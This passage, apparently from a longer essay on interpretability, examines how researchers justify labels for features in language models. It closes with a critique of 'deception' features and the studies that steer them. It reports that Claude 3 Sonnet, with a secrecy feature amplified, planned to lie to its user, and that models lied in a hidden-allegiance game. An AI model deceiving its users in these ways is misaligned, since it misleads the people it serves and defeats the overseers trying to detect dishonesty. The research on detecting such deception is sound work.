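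Some of the method's interventions also provide stronger evidence than others. The researchers hold the early layers at chosen values while they change a feature, so some effects on other features within those layers are guaranteed to agree with the graph. Lindsey and colleagues therefore treat changes in the model's output as the most important check. The method also holds attention patterns fixed, so the graph shows what information moved between tokens but not why it moved.

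An attribution graph explains only one prompt, which is its biggest difference from the curve detector analysis when judging a label. The weights into a curve detector apply to every image, so a second cause of firing would have to appear somewhere among them. A graph that explains why feature 2,071 fired on a passage about a footbridge would not explain why it also fires on recipes.

Ameisen and colleagues tried to read the weights between dictionary features directly, but found large weights between features that never fire together. Such weights have no effect on ordinary text. To filter them out, they multiplied the weight V from feature i to feature j by a measure of how active i is when j fires:

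adjusted weight = V × (average of a_i × a_j) / (average of a_j)

Here a_i and a_j are the two activations. If the weight is 3, the adjusted weight is 0 when the features never fire together, and 6 when feature i has an activation of 2 whenever j fires. Many more of the strongest connections made sense after this adjustment. But the adjusted weights depend heavily on which features tend to fire together, so they bring back some of the reliance on a dataset that reading the weights was supposed to avoid.

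### Circuits made of neurons

*Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (Arora, Wu and colleagues, 2026) suggests that tracing doesn't always need a dictionary. The paper traces circuits through the individual neurons of Llama 3.1 8B, a public language model. Neurons had looked like a poor choice in earlier comparisons because the circuits contained far too many of them.

Earlier work had measured each layer's output, after the layer had mixed its neurons together. Arora and colleagues measured the neurons' own activations instead, which made the circuits about 100 times smaller. They also estimated each neuron's contribution more accurately, using one backward pass through the model instead of ten.

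They tested the circuits on choosing a verb that agrees with its subject, as in "The parents are". The score m is how strongly the model prefers the right form of the verb to the wrong one, and they switched neurons off by holding them at their average activation. The first measure, faithfulness, shows how much of the preference survives when only the circuit is working:

faithfulness = (m with only the circuit − m with nothing) / (m with the full model − m with nothing)

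The second measure, completeness, applies the same formula to the model with only the circuit switched off. Suppose the full model scores "are" 4 points higher than the alternative. The gap is 3.8 points with the circuit alone, 0.2 with everything else alone, and 0 with all the neurons switched off. Faithfulness is then 0.95 and completeness is 0.05. A perfect circuit would score 1 on faithfulness and 0 on completeness. Arora and colleagues found circuits of about 200 neurons that came close to perfect scores on both, and these circuits were about as small as those made from SAE features.

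Building a circuit from the model's own neurons removes a source of error, because the circuit doesn't depend on how well a dictionary reconstructs their activations. It also avoids having to train a dictionary. The researchers also repeated one of Lindsey and colleagues' case studies, in which a model names the capital of the state that contains a given city. They found small groups of neurons for steps such as getting from the city to the state, and could change the model's answer by steering those neurons.

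But finding a small circuit doesn't show that each of its neurons has a clear meaning. A neuron can be essential for choosing "are" and also fire for Korean text. The agreement sentences also followed four simple templates, so the scores show that the circuits work on those sentences, but not that each neuron has the same role elsewhere.

Researchers also disagree about how to describe the mechanism of addition. *A Geometric Calculator Inside a Neural Network*, from the interpretability company Goodfire, describes a general-purpose addition module in Llama 3.1 8B that works on circular representations of numbers. A summary from IAIFI, an American institute for AI and physics, describes language models that place numbers on a helix and manipulate it to add. The researchers checked this account with interventions.

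These accounts don't necessarily conflict with the addition table in Claude 3.5 Haiku. The models are different, and the accounts may also describe the same computation in different ways. If a model places the ten digits around a circle, 36 degrees apart, then 6 is at 216 degrees and 9 is at 324. Adding the angles gives 540 degrees, one full turn plus 180, which is the position of 5. A dictionary that breaks this rotation into separate features might well contain one that fires when the angles are 216 and 324, and a researcher would label it "6 + 9".

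Ameisen and colleagues suggest that the addition-table features may result partly from how the model and the dictionary are built. If so, "6 + 9" could be an accurate label for when the feature fires, even though the model has no separate table entry for that sum.

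## Whether a meaning can be justified without the mechanism

Tracing the ten curve detectors took months, and an attribution graph explains a model's computation on only one prompt. Researchers have therefore labelled millions of features without tracing them. If justifying a label requires a mechanistic account, almost none of these labels are justified.

There are at least four views on whether someone can justify a claim about a feature's meaning without knowing the mechanism. Some people think evidence from inputs can be enough. Others think the mechanism is necessary because a feature's meaning is its use in the network. A third group thinks meaning depends on things outside the network, and a fourth thinks the evidence needed depends on the claim.

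These views often fail to distinguish two claims: that a feature would have no content without the mechanism, and that nobody could know its content without studying the mechanism. In *Propositional Interpretability in Artificial Intelligence* (2025), the philosopher David Chalmers distinguishes what a symbol or state means from what makes it mean that. The sign "+" means addition because of how a community uses it, but a pupil can learn its meaning from a teacher without studying the community. Similarly, a feature might have its content because of how the network computes and uses it, and a researcher might still learn that content from a set of passages.

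### Evidence from inputs

Olah, Goh and colleagues discuss a neuron that seems to detect dog heads in any pose, and call feature visualisation and dataset examples together "already quite a strong argument" for this reading. They think the two methods complement each other. Everything in a feature visualisation is there because it raised the activation, so the image shows something that causes the neuron to fire. Dataset examples show how the neuron behaves in practice, and whether a second kind of image excites it.

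People often reason this way about simple devices. You can establish that an alarm responds to smoke by holding smoke and other things under it, without knowing whether it detects smoke with a light beam or a radioactive source.

Neuroscience is also a precedent, because dataset examples, synthetic examples and tuning curves are classic methods for studying vision. Olah and colleagues think their case for the curve detectors meets that field's standards. *The Cognitive Revolution in Interpretability* (Davies and Khakzar, 2024) compares the search for the inputs that activate a neuron most strongly with an old hypothesis about "gnostic cells", brain cells that each fire only for one specific thing, such as your grandmother.

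The neuroscience precedent for justifying a meaning without the mechanism is weaker than it looks. The remark about neuroscience's standards refers to all seven arguments for the curve detectors, and three of those use evidence from circuits. The gnostic cell is only a hypothesis, and Davies and Khakzar warn that nothing guarantees a similar match between neurons and properties in artificial networks.

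Many neuroscientists also want evidence beyond a cell's responses. Baker and colleagues cite a standard that changing the activity should change what the animal perceives, and preventing it should impair perception. For example, intervening on MT, a region of the monkey cortex that responds to motion, changed monkeys' decisions about which way a field of dots was moving. In humans, electrically stimulating a region that responds to faces makes people see something face-like, and damage to it impairs face recognition but spares other visual abilities. Gathering this evidence doesn't require knowing how the cells compute motion or faces.

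Researchers can also learn something about use from inputs if they watch how the system behaves. According to some studies, frogs try to catch cardboard cutouts that share only the general shape and movement of worms, so the frog's hunting seems to rely only on properties that worms and cutouts share. Baker and colleagues add that this inference would fail if frogs used a different mechanism for unnatural objects.

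Testing the smoke alarm with smoke is good evidence that smoke sets it off, but testing inputs alone can miss other triggers. An alarm with a light beam can also go off in steam, and someone who doesn't know about the beam may never think to try steam. Knowing the mechanism is therefore especially useful for finding exceptions. Similarly, tracing how a model does addition led researchers to an explanation of the 6 + 9 feature that its examples didn't suggest.

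### Meaning as use

Lewis Smith, who works on interpretability at Google DeepMind, thinks that some features make no sense in isolation. In *The ‘strong’ feature hypothesis could be wrong*, he adapts one of Wittgenstein's ideas about words and proposes that a feature's meaning is its use in the network.

His main example is a loop counter, which many computer programs use to count how many times they have repeated a step. The count has a clear role in the program but doesn't have to correspond to anything in the program's input or output.

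Suppose a network had learned Euclid's method for finding the largest number that divides two others. You divide the larger number by the smaller, then divide the smaller by the remainder, and continue until nothing is left over. For 27 and 21, the remainders are 6, 3 and 0, so the method takes three divisions and the answer is 3. A feature that fired whenever the count ended at three might have these inputs among its strongest:

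| Input | Remainders | Answer |
|---|---|---|
| 27 and 21 | 6, 3, 0 | 3 |
| 100 and 35 | 30, 5, 0 | 5 |
| 8 and 3 | 2, 1, 0 | 1 |

The pairs share a property, since Euclid's method takes three divisions for each. A researcher who saw only the inputs and answers would probably not find it, because people are unlikely to think of it without knowing or guessing the method. Some property of the input always matches a feature's firing, because a network computes every activation from its input.

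The loop counter therefore shows that a researcher may need to know the mechanism to think of the right label, but they could test the label without it by trying new pairs of numbers. Smith doesn't claim to have found such a counter in a real model, though he would be surprised if every feature could be interpreted in terms of inputs and outputs.

Smith's second example comes from his own work on small language models, which have to choose the right verb in sentences like "the keys that the man lost are". Several SAE features seemed to encode whether the noun was singular or plural. Across the whole dataset, though, the top-activating examples of many of these features looked more specific. Smith argues that this doesn't make their meaning within the circuit narrower.

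Imagine that one such feature fires most strongly on plural job titles, such as "nurses" and "pilots". A researcher would probably label it "plural job titles" from those examples. But if the feature also fires on "keys" and raises the probability of "are", it works as a plural feature in this sentence. A researcher could discover this without tracing anything, by reading examples where the feature fires weakly and by ablating it. However, a feature may do one job in these sentences and another elsewhere. No single label would then be right everywhere, so the researcher would have to say which computation the label describes. Smith mentions the observation briefly and gives no counts, so it is weak evidence about how common such features are.

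Third, Smith asks how much it explains to say that a network recognises Arabic "with an Arabic feature". The feature might only detect letters of the Arabic alphabet, or it might also be sensitive to grammar. Researchers can look for evidence by testing the feature on Persian, which uses a version of the Arabic alphabet, and on Arabic written in Latin letters. If it fires on the Persian but not on the Arabic in Latin letters, "Arabic script" is a better label than "Arabic".

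That result would improve the label without explaining how the network recognises the script. Davies and Khakzar separate these aims, calling the study of what a model represents semantic interpretation and the study of the operations it performs on those representations algorithmic interpretation. Failing at algorithmic interpretation doesn't by itself undermine a semantic interpretation.

Smith also points out that a system can act on knowledge that no feature represents. A chess program may choose a move because a search 200 moves deep favoured it, without storing the reasons anywhere. A catalogue of features can therefore miss some of what drives a model's behaviour, but this doesn't make its labels wrong.

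### Structure that the model ignores

Some interpretability researchers doubt a feature's label even when the label passes every test on inputs. Activations inherit patterns from the data, including some that the model never uses. An SAE trained only on activations can therefore learn features that describe the activations but play no part in the model's computation.

Suppose a model receives two numbers, x and y, and outputs 3x + 2y, and every pair in the data happens to lie on a circle of radius 1. An SAE could describe these points with features for short arcs of the circle, one of which fires only near the top. The label "near the top of the circle" might have perfect precision and recall. But the model would calculate 3x + 2y the same way for points off the circle, so the circle is a fact about the data and plays no part in the computation.

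Ablating the arc feature might not expose the mistake. Removing it would lower y, which would change the output, and the researcher might conclude that the model uses information about arcs.

The preference for sparsity can mislead too. Suppose a model represents colour and shape separately, and later layers read each one independently. Every object is red or blue, and square or round. An SAE with four features could have one for each colour and one for each shape, so two features are active for every object. It could instead have one for each combination, such as "red square", so only one is active.

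If the colour and shape directions are at right angles and each has an activation of 1, the feature activations add up to 2 with separate features, but only √2, or about 1.4, with a combined feature. The training penalty is therefore lower for a combined "red square" feature, although the model has no unit for red squares. This mistake is less serious than the first, because a researcher could still learn what red does by comparing the effects of "red square" and "red circle".

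One response is to train features on their downstream effects. An ordinary SAE learns to reconstruct the activations, but researchers can train one to keep the model's output the same when the reconstruction replaces the activations. In the circle example, this removes the reason to learn arcs, because a single direction, with x and y weighted 3 to 2, is enough to preserve the output.

The critics reply that this concedes their point, since the researcher now needs information about the model's computation to find its features. They also doubt that current techniques solve the whole problem. For example, if a layer only rotates the points, its output still lies on a circle, and a transcoder may find arcs again.

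I would conclude only that a claim about what the model uses needs evidence from outside the activations. Training on the model's output provides some of that evidence, even if nobody knows the steps between the feature and the output. The circle example is a good reason to distrust labels based only on activations, but it doesn't justify demanding a complete trace for every feature.

### The regress of labels

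Requiring the mechanism raises another problem, because a circuit explains one feature through earlier features, whose labels also need justification. Researchers could make sense of the weights leading into the curve detectors because they had already given the earlier neurons names such as "line detector".

*Visualizing Weights*, an article on image models, compares this with reverse-engineering a computer program, where people assign variable names to the values in the machine's registers. It describes feature visualisations as automatic variable names for neurons. But a feature visualisation is a picture of the input that activates a neuron most strongly. If such inputs can't justify a label without a mechanism, they can't justify the names of the earlier neurons either. Each of those neurons would need its own circuit, which would contain still earlier neurons to name.

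Labeling mistakes can also accumulate. If an explanation of a circuit depends on eight labels, each with an independent 90% chance of being right, the chance that all are right is 0.9⁸, or 43%. Polysemantic neurons make this worse. Olah and colleagues point out that when a neuron with five meanings connects to another with five, the researcher effectively has 25 connections to consider at once.

One way to stop the regress is to follow the connections back to something that needs no label, such as a pixel value, which is the brightness of one colour at one point. The curve detectors are only a few layers away from the pixels.

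Explanations of ordinary programs have the same structure. In *Making AI Intelligible*, Cappelen and Dever (2021) describe a short program that checks whether a number is prime by dividing it by smaller numbers. Their explanation assumes that one symbol in the code stands for finding a remainder, and they note that a more complete explanation would go down to the lower-level architecture. The more complete explanation can end at the operations the machine carries out.

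Tracing a neuron back to pixels shows only what makes it fire, not whether it represents a pattern of brightness or the curved rim of an object. Tokens leave even more open. A researcher can be certain that the model received the token "bridge", but that token appears in passages about rivers, ships and card games. Tracing forward ends at next-token probabilities. Like pixels and tokens, these need no label, but they don't establish what a feature represents either.

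Someone can know a network's whole mechanism and still not know what its parts mean. Cappelen and Dever imagine Lucie, whose bank refuses her a mortgage because a neural network gave her a low credit score. The network has ten layers of 128 neurons, and the bank shows her all of its roughly 150,000 connections and every step of the calculation. She points to a neuron with an output of 13,483 and asks what that number means. She can't find the answer in the calculation. Someone would have to group the calculations into meaningful parts, and those parts would again need labels.

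The labels of connected neurons can support one another, like crossing answers in a crossword. The weights from the earlier curve detectors to the later ones form a curve. This would be unlikely if the earlier neurons detected something else, so the circuit raises confidence in the labels researchers used to interpret it.

A mechanistic account works only if evidence from inputs gives its first labels some credibility. Anyone who thinks such evidence is worthless without a mechanism therefore has trouble explaining how researchers could justify the account. The milder view, that inputs provide real but incomplete evidence, avoids this problem.

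### Content outside the network

Cappelen and Dever think that researchers who search a network's internals for content are mostly looking in the wrong place. They compare the search to examining a krone coin to find out why it has value. The coin's value depends on how people use it, so its atoms and the ridges on its edge won't explain it.

They defend externalism, the view that content depends partly on a system's relations to its environment and society. Someone who grows up around water and someone who grows up around a different clear liquid may have beliefs about different liquids, even if their brains are organised the same way internally. In the Lucie example, the programmers trained the network on old cases that human assessors had scored for creditworthiness, which helps explain why its output is about creditworthiness.

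If externalism is right, features with the same mechanism can mean different things. Suppose a network adds up eight numbers and has a feature that fires when the total passes 600. One copy runs in a lift, where the numbers are the passengers' weights in kilograms. An identical copy runs in a shop, where they are the prices of items in a basket. In the lift, the feature seems to stand for an overload, and in the shop, for an order that qualifies for free delivery. The networks' parameters, activations and internal effects are the same, so no ablation or trace could distinguish the two meanings. A researcher would have to find out where the numbers come from.

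External relations are less helpful for distinguishing features within one network. Programmers could compare the credit network's outputs with the assessors' scores, but nobody had scores to compare with the activations of feature 2,071. A recipe feature in the same model has the same training data, users and surrounding society. The two features differ in which inputs activate them and how they affect later layers.

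Cappelen and Dever allow for this, since they say that a system's internal state may help fix content. They are still tempted to conclude that knowledge of internal structure is irrelevant to explaining an AI system's decisions, because people have always explained one another's actions without knowing how brains compute. That conclusion goes too far, since they acknowledge that their account reveals nothing about the internal reasoning behind Lucie's score, which is the kind of thing researchers hope to learn by labelling inner features.

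Chalmers suggests three ways to accommodate externalism. An interpreter can take facts about the environment into account, settle for narrow content, which depends only on the system's internal state, or do something in between, such as using facts about the environment where they are available and relatively narrow content where they are not. For example, "the clear liquid around here" can usually replace "water" with little loss. The equivalent for feature 2,071 might be "whatever these texts call a bridge". That is usually enough for steering a language model, because two contents that share a mechanism lead the model to write the same text.

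A more radical option is to stop talking about content and treat a feature's firing as evidence, as people do with a smoke alarm. Cappelen and Dever consider this option for a network that detects stop signs, but object that training shows only that some property, which they call S, separated most of the photographs with stop signs from most of those without. A few pieces of coloured tape can make such a network miss a sign that any person would recognise, so a photograph of a stop sign can lack S.

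They conclude that people have no good reason to rely on the network for new cases. That seems too strong, because a test on randomly chosen new photographs is a good reason to rely on it for similar photographs. But the test is much weaker evidence about signs with tape on them. A mechanistic account could help there by showing what S is, so the objection supports a larger role for internal structure than they give it.

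### Matching the evidence to the claim

On the fourth view, how much evidence a label needs depends on what someone uses it to claim. *Curve Detectors* gives different evidence for each of its claims: feature visualisation and attribution for causality, drawn curves for generality, and the sorted photographs for purity.

Baker and colleagues likewise don't rank a definition of representation based on use above one based on information, because different projects need different definitions. If researchers find usable information inside a system, they can explain how the system could perform a task. To explain how it actually does, they have to show that the system uses the information.

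The evidence needed also depends on the kind of meaning. According to Chalmers, theories of meaning based on information work well for perception but less well for abstract concepts such as addition or democracy. Theories based on use handle abstract concepts better but often don't determine a single meaning. The inputs that activate a feature should therefore be better evidence that it means "curve" than that it means "6 + 9".

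Applied to the five claims about feature 2,071, this view gives different answers:

| Claim | Does it need a mechanistic account? |
|---|---|
| When it fires strongly, the passage mentions a bridge | No, a random sample of strong firings is enough |
| The bridge makes it fire | No, edited passages can show this, though a trace may suggest better edits |
| It fires for bridges in general | No, varied passages about bridges can show this |
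| It fires for nothing else | Not for common exceptions, but a trace may reveal rare ones |
| The network uses it as information about bridges | In part, because the researcher has to show what later layers do with it |

The fourth row reflects a limit of sampling, which is that a sample can miss rare exceptions. If the text mentions a bridge in all 300 randomly chosen firings, the researcher can be 95% confident that no more than about 1% of firings are exceptions. An exception that accounts for one firing in 10,000 would almost certainly be missing from the sample, but it might be visible in the weights.

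This view is risky because a short label doesn't show which claim the evidence supports. Chalmers discusses a feature of Claude 3 Sonnet labelled "sycophancy", which is active when the model flatters someone. A model can be sycophantic without having a concept of sycophancy, so the feature may reflect the model's tendency to flatter rather than represent the concept. The word "feature" is also ambiguous. *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* (2026) lists four things researchers use it for, including single neurons and parts of circuits, and attributes the ambiguity to real disagreement about the right level of analysis. Researchers who take the fourth view therefore have to publish the claim their evidence supports along with the label.

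On this view, someone who thinks a feature gets its content from its use can also accept labels based on inputs, provided that inputs have proved to be a reliable sign of use. A team could check this by tracing 50 randomly chosen features and comparing the results with the features' existing labels. If 45 labels held up, an untraced feature from the same dictionary would have roughly a 90% chance of having a good label, with a margin of error from about 79% to 96%.

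The closest existing check is a comparison by Gur-Arieh and colleagues. They used the tokens that a feature promotes instead of a full trace, and found that fewer than half of the pairs of labels matched.

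## Judging a published label: features called deception

A slightly wrong label on a bridge feature does little harm. Researchers have drawn more serious conclusions from features labelled "deception", including about whether language models are honest when they deny being conscious. "Deception" is also a more ambiguous label than "bridge". A feature with this label might respond to text in which people deceive one another, or it might be active when the model itself is deceiving its user. An auditor trying to catch a lying model needs a feature of the second kind.

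### The features in Claude 3 Sonnet

Templeton and colleagues list ten features of Claude 3 Sonnet under the heading of deception and social manipulation. Claude wrote most of the descriptions, which range from "descriptions of people fooling, tricking, or deceiving others" to "expressions of empathy or relating to someone else's experience". A feature's place on the list is therefore not evidence that it has much to do with lying.

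One of these features has two labels. The main text calls it "treacherous turns", a term from AI safety for an AI that cooperates until it is strong enough to stop. The published examples concern a bait-and-switch in a company takeover, a platform that introduces adverts once it dominates its market, and a prosecutor who can go back on a promise after a confession. The appendix describes the feature as people exposing their true goals after a triggering event, which fits the examples better because none of them is about an AI.

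Another feature, labelled "secrecy or discreetness", has examples about black-ops missions, secret court orders and a donation to a synagogue under a false name. All of these involve hiding something, but some may not involve deception that matters to an auditor.

The team drew these examples from public text collections, which contain none of the user-assistant conversations Anthropic used to fine-tune Claude. The examples can therefore show that a feature responds to stories about liars, but not what it does when Sonnet lies to a user.

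Steering provided stronger evidence. The team held the secrecy feature at five times its maximum activation and gave Sonnet a scratchpad to reason in before answering. Sonnet used it to plan to lie to the user and keep a secret. The team couldn't get a useful effect by steering with a direction built from a few example prompts about secrecy, so not all steering related to secrecy works. The feature can evidently move Sonnet towards secretive behaviour, but the experiment used a strength far outside the feature's normal range, and it doesn't show whether the feature is active when Sonnet misleads someone without steering.

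Templeton and colleagues examined one false statement that Sonnet makes by default. If a user asks it to forget a word, it replies that it has, although a model of this type can't. They noticed that one of the features active just before the answer was labelled "internal conflicts and dilemmas", and its examples describe people unsure what to do. When they held this feature at twice its maximum activation, Sonnet's reply included the word and stated that it couldn't forget. Raising a feature for openness and honesty also produced an accurate answer. Someone who knew only that the first feature was active before a false statement might have labelled it "deception" and expected raising it to make Sonnet's answers less honest.

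The researchers warn against reading much into the existence of such features, which doesn't surprise them because Sonnet was trained on many stories of people betraying each other. They also distinguish between knowing about lies, being capable of lying, and actually lying. They say their work doesn't show that any of the features are useful for safety.

Templeton and colleagues do give one reason for optimism, which is that some features respond both to discussions of a concept and to instances of it. The feature for security vulnerabilities, for example, fires on discussions of insecure code and on insecure code itself. If deception features behave likewise, a feature found through stories about lying might also fire when the model lies. The researchers call this observation very preliminary. Code is also an easier case, because the vulnerability is in the text. Whether a model's statement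 is a lie depends on what information the model has, which may not appear in the text.

### Steering deception and asking about consciousness

Templeton and colleagues left open which features activate when someone asks Claude about its subjective experience. Berg, de Lucena and Rosenblatt (2025) studied a related question in other models in *Large Language Models Report Subjective Experience Under Self-Referential Processing*. They first prompted seven GPT, Claude and Gemini models to focus on their own focus and continuously feed their output back into their input. The models then reported an experience in 66% to 100% of trials. Six of the seven did so in at most 2% of trials when given a prompt about Roman history, a prompt about consciousness as a concept, or no prompt. The seventh, Claude 4 Opus, reported an experience in every trial with no prompt.

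The models might have been role-playing. To test this, Berg and colleagues used Llama 3.3 70B and picked SAE features from Goodfire with labels such as "acts of deception and dishonesty", "tactical deception and misdirection methods" and "the assistant is actively roleplaying a character or persona". After the self-focus prompt, they asked Llama whether it was conscious and told it to answer honestly. In each trial of the main experiment, they steered two to four of these features together, either down (suppression) or up (amplification).

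As checks, they also repeated the steering with the other prompts, tested the model on TruthfulQA (817 questions that invite common misconceptions), and asked it for content that developers train models to avoid.

| Measure | Features suppressed | Features amplified |
|---|---|---|
| Claims to be conscious after the self-focus prompt | 96% | 16% |
| Claims after the other prompts, or none | 0% | 0% |
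| Truthful answers on TruthfulQA | 44% | 20% |
| Toxic content, on a scale from 1 to 5 | 1.00 | 2.05 |
| Political bias, on the same scale | 1.35 | 1.90 |
| Violent, sexual and self-harm content, on the same scale | 1.00 to 1.05 | 1.00 to 1.10 |

Berg and colleagues argue that if the claims were role-play, amplifying the features should have produced more claims. It produced fewer, so they suggest that this result, taken at face value, means the models may be role-playing their denials instead. They don't claim that the models are conscious.

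This argument depends entirely on the features' labels. Without them, the finding is that pushing Llama along certain directions makes it answer "no", and pushing it the other way makes it answer "yes". The difference between 96% and 16%, with 50 trials each, is far too large to be chance, but at least five interpretations of the features predict it.

### Five readings of one result

| What the features stand for | Why amplifying them would produce denials | A test that is missing |
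|---|---|---|
| Deception as a topic | The model brings up illusions and pretence, and so describes its awareness as fake | Ask for plain facts, such as the capital of France. The topic may creep in, but the answers should stay right |
| Fiction | The model treats the self-focus exercise as pretence and steps out of it | Record the features while the unsteered model plays a character, and while it does the exercise |
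| Denial | The model becomes more likely to say "no" to anything | Ask whether it lacks consciousness, so that "no" amounts to a claim to be conscious |
| The tone of a disclaimer | The model recites that it is only an AI | Steer a feature for such disclaimers and compare the results |
| The model's own deceiving | The model lies about an experience that it represents itself as having | Record the features while the unsteered model lies, makes honest mistakes and describes other people's lies |

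The published answers fit the first reading well. With the features amplified, Llama described itself in one answer as "a machine designed to maintain the illusion of awareness" and its words in another as "a fabrication of awareness". Similarly, when Anthropic's researchers amplified the Golden Gate Bridge feature, Sonnet began talking about the bridge. A model trying to hide its consciousness would have little reason to say that its words were fabricated. But Berg and colleagues selected these answers as representative, and a count of how often amplified answers mention pretence would be better evidence.

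The results don't fit the role-play labels well. One feature is labeled "instructions to maintain roleplay by concealing artificial nature". If amplifying it made Llama follow such instructions, Llama should pretend to be human and say that it is conscious. Instead, Llama denied being conscious. The label may still describe the inputs that activate the feature, since an instruction to hide that you're an AI usually has to mention that you are one. But it describes the feature's effect poorly, and the argument about role-play depends on the label describing that effect.

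*Who Put the I in AI?* (2026), which criticises the study's conclusion, offers a different version of the fiction reading. Llama was trained on a great deal of human writing about inner experience, and it may continue in that style without representing what it does as a performance. Role-play features would then have no part in the claims, so suppressing them wouldn't stop the claims. Berg and colleagues mention this possibility among the study's limitations, and it answers their argument that role-play would have responded differently to steering. But it doesn't explain why amplifying the features turns the claims into denials, so it has to be combined with one of the other readings.

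Denial is worth testing because features that researchers connect with deception often seem to concern negation. *Transcoders for Investigating Deception in Language Models* (2026) lists the ten deception-related features that occurred most often in its circuits. One is labeled "negation", another is labeled "negation and inability", and several of the rest concern privacy or hiding. However, the features suppressed in Llama can't be the only source of its denials, because suppressing them never led to a claim of experience after the history prompt, the consciousness prompt or no prompt.

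That result also weakens an argument by Berg and colleagues that the denials are role-played. They point out that models give nearly identical, scripted-sounding disclaimers in the control conditions. But if the steered features produced Llama's denials, suppressing those features should have removed at least some denials in those conditions. Llama's denials there might instead be true, because it has no experience to report without the self-focus prompt, but then their scripted wording is not evidence of role-play.

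Berg and colleagues themselves describe the amplified answers as resembling the disclaimers that models learn in fine-tuning. They tested whether suppressing the features loosens a model's learned restraint in general. If it did, Llama should have written more violent, toxic or sexual content, but its scores stayed at or near the bottom of the scale. This is good evidence against a general loosening, but the features may still have to do with disclaimers about AI minds specifically. Templeton and colleagues found such a feature in Sonnet, for statements that machines lack consciousness, emotions or moral agency.

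It is unclear how strongly Llama's training favours such disclaimers. *Consciousness with the Serial Numbers Filed Off* (2026) compared 115 models and found that those from Meta, which makes Llama, almost never denied being conscious, while models from Alibaba and the Allen Institute for AI did so in 80% to 95% of cases. Its conversations differed from the questions put to Llama, and language models did the scoring. But the gap suggests that denial depends heavily on the developer, so it would be useful to repeat the steering on models from several developers. Berg and colleagues say that isolating the effects of fine-tuning will require models that haven't been fine-tuned.

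Steering unrelated features, such as those for cooking or formal prose, would be a helpful control for every reading, but the text of the study does not report this test. If steering these features also moved Llama from "yes" to "no", the labels would not explain the result. The transcoder study does include this kind of comparison, ranking its two target features against groups of control features.

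### Is the model itself deceiving?

The best evidence that the features relate to Llama's own honesty comes from TruthfulQA. Suppressing the features led to more truthful answers than amplifying them in 28 of 29 question categories, most of which, like law and proverbs, have nothing to do with consciousness.

The scores of 44% and 20% don't show that suppression made Llama more truthful, because the text gives no score for the unsteered model. Suppression helped if that score was 30%, but both interventions made Llama worse if it was 60%. Another problem is that the benchmark measures accuracy, and a model that repeats a popular myth may be wrong without lying. A judge model saw each question and answer and marked the answer as truthful or deceptive, so a sincere mistake and a lie received the same mark.

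It is also unclear what suppression removed. Berg and colleagues report the effects of steering, but not whether the features are active when Llama denies being conscious without steering, as they should be if the denials are lies and the labels are right. If the features were inactive when Llama answered, there was nothing to suppress, and steering only gave them negative values, which they never have without intervention.

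DeLeeuw, Sharma and colleagues (2025), in *The Secret Agenda*, tested deception features on something closer to a lie. In their game, the model secretly leads one team, and the other players demand to know which team it is on. Telling the truth would probably lose it the game. All 38 models they tried lied at least once.

They then steered Llama 3.3 70B with Goodfire's features in a version of the game about snails and slugs. Llama was the secret leader of the slugs but said it was a snail. It kept saying so whether they set the feature labelled "tactical deception and misdirection methods" to −1 or +1. The same label appears among the features in the consciousness study, where steering went only to 0.6 in either direction. Turning down other deception features didn't stop the lie either, but turning down a feature for bananas did stop Llama from mentioning bananas.

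These results are consistent with the features representing deception as a topic. A deception feature may control whether the model talks about deception, just as a banana feature controls talk of bananas, and a liar need not mention deception. Results from a second model, a Gemma model, also fit this reading. Its features labelled "deception and betrayal", "deception and manipulation", "falsehoods in political speech" and "misinformation in news contexts" stayed inactive during most of the lies, and only one for secrecy was reliably active.

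DeLeeuw and colleagues call their findings preliminary, and they give no counts for the steering trials. Several features might also have to change together before a lie disappears. More fundamentally, the model lies as part of a game, so it might represent the lie as a legal move. *Exploitation Without Deception* (2026) also found no effect on deception from steering features linked to antisocial personality traits in the same Llama model, but it used only five samples per condition.

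Researchers can also look for dishonest denials without relying on deception labels. In *No Reliable Evidence of Self-Reported Sentience in Large Language Models*, Kaiser and Enderby (2026) trained classifiers to predict from a model's activations whether the true answer to a question is yes, whatever the model is about to output. The training questions had known answers, and the researchers sometimes instructed the model to say "yes" or "no" regardless of the truth. They added questions about dangerous knowledge that a model may have learned to deny having, such as how to assemble firearms.

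When asked, Qwen, Llama and GPT-OSS models said they were not sentient, and the classifiers gave no clear evidence that this was untruthful. If the denials were lies, the classifiers should have output "yes" while the models answered "no".

This doesn't contradict the steering result, because Kaiser and Enderby asked their questions without the self-focus prompt, and suppression produced no claims without that prompt either. They suggest combining the two approaches in future work. A researcher could run the classifiers on Llama after the self-focus prompt, with and without suppression. If suppression made Llama answer "yes" while the classifiers still indicated "no", it would be hard to argue that suppression had made Llama more honest. The classifiers would need scrutiny too, since "truth" is also a label on a direction in activation space.

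Consciousness is a poor subject for testing a deception label because nobody knows which answer would be the lie. The label should first pass tests on questions where researchers know the correct answer and have evidence that the model has learned it. The tests should also go beyond lies that the model is instructed to tell. *Pressure-Testing Deception Probes in LLMs* (2026) recommends studying deception that emerges when a model is working towards a goal and has an incentive to deceive.

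### Matching the wording to the evidence

The wordings below run from modest to ambitious, but, like the five claims about feature 2,071, they don't all follow from one another.

| Evidence | Wording it permits | Where the cases stand |
|---|---|---|
| The top twenty passages share the theme | "Its strongest inputs in this corpus mention deception" | Sonnet's features, although "secrecy" or "revealing one's true goals" fits some of them better |
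| Random firings of every strength and held-out passages fit the label | "It responds to text about deception" | None of the studies above reports this for its deception features |
| It also stays inactive on harmless secrets, fiction and plain denials | "It responds to deception, and not to these related things" | None |
| Steering changes the model's answers in a way that several readings predict | "Changing these features changes how often the model says it is conscious" | The Llama features steered by Berg and colleagues, after one kind of prompt |
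| Steering produces behaviour that fits the label, and steering unrelated features doesn't | "Raising it makes the model plan to deceive" | Sonnet's secrecy feature comes close, at five times its maximum and without the comparison |
| It is active when the unsteered model lies, and inactive during honest mistakes and stories about liars | "It is active when the model is deceiving" | Four Gemma features tested by DeLeeuw and colleagues mostly failed the first half. The secrecy feature passed it, but nobody tested the second |
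| It tracks the model's own lies, later layers use that information, and correcting a misfire improves what the model does next | "The model uses it to represent that it is deceiving" | None |
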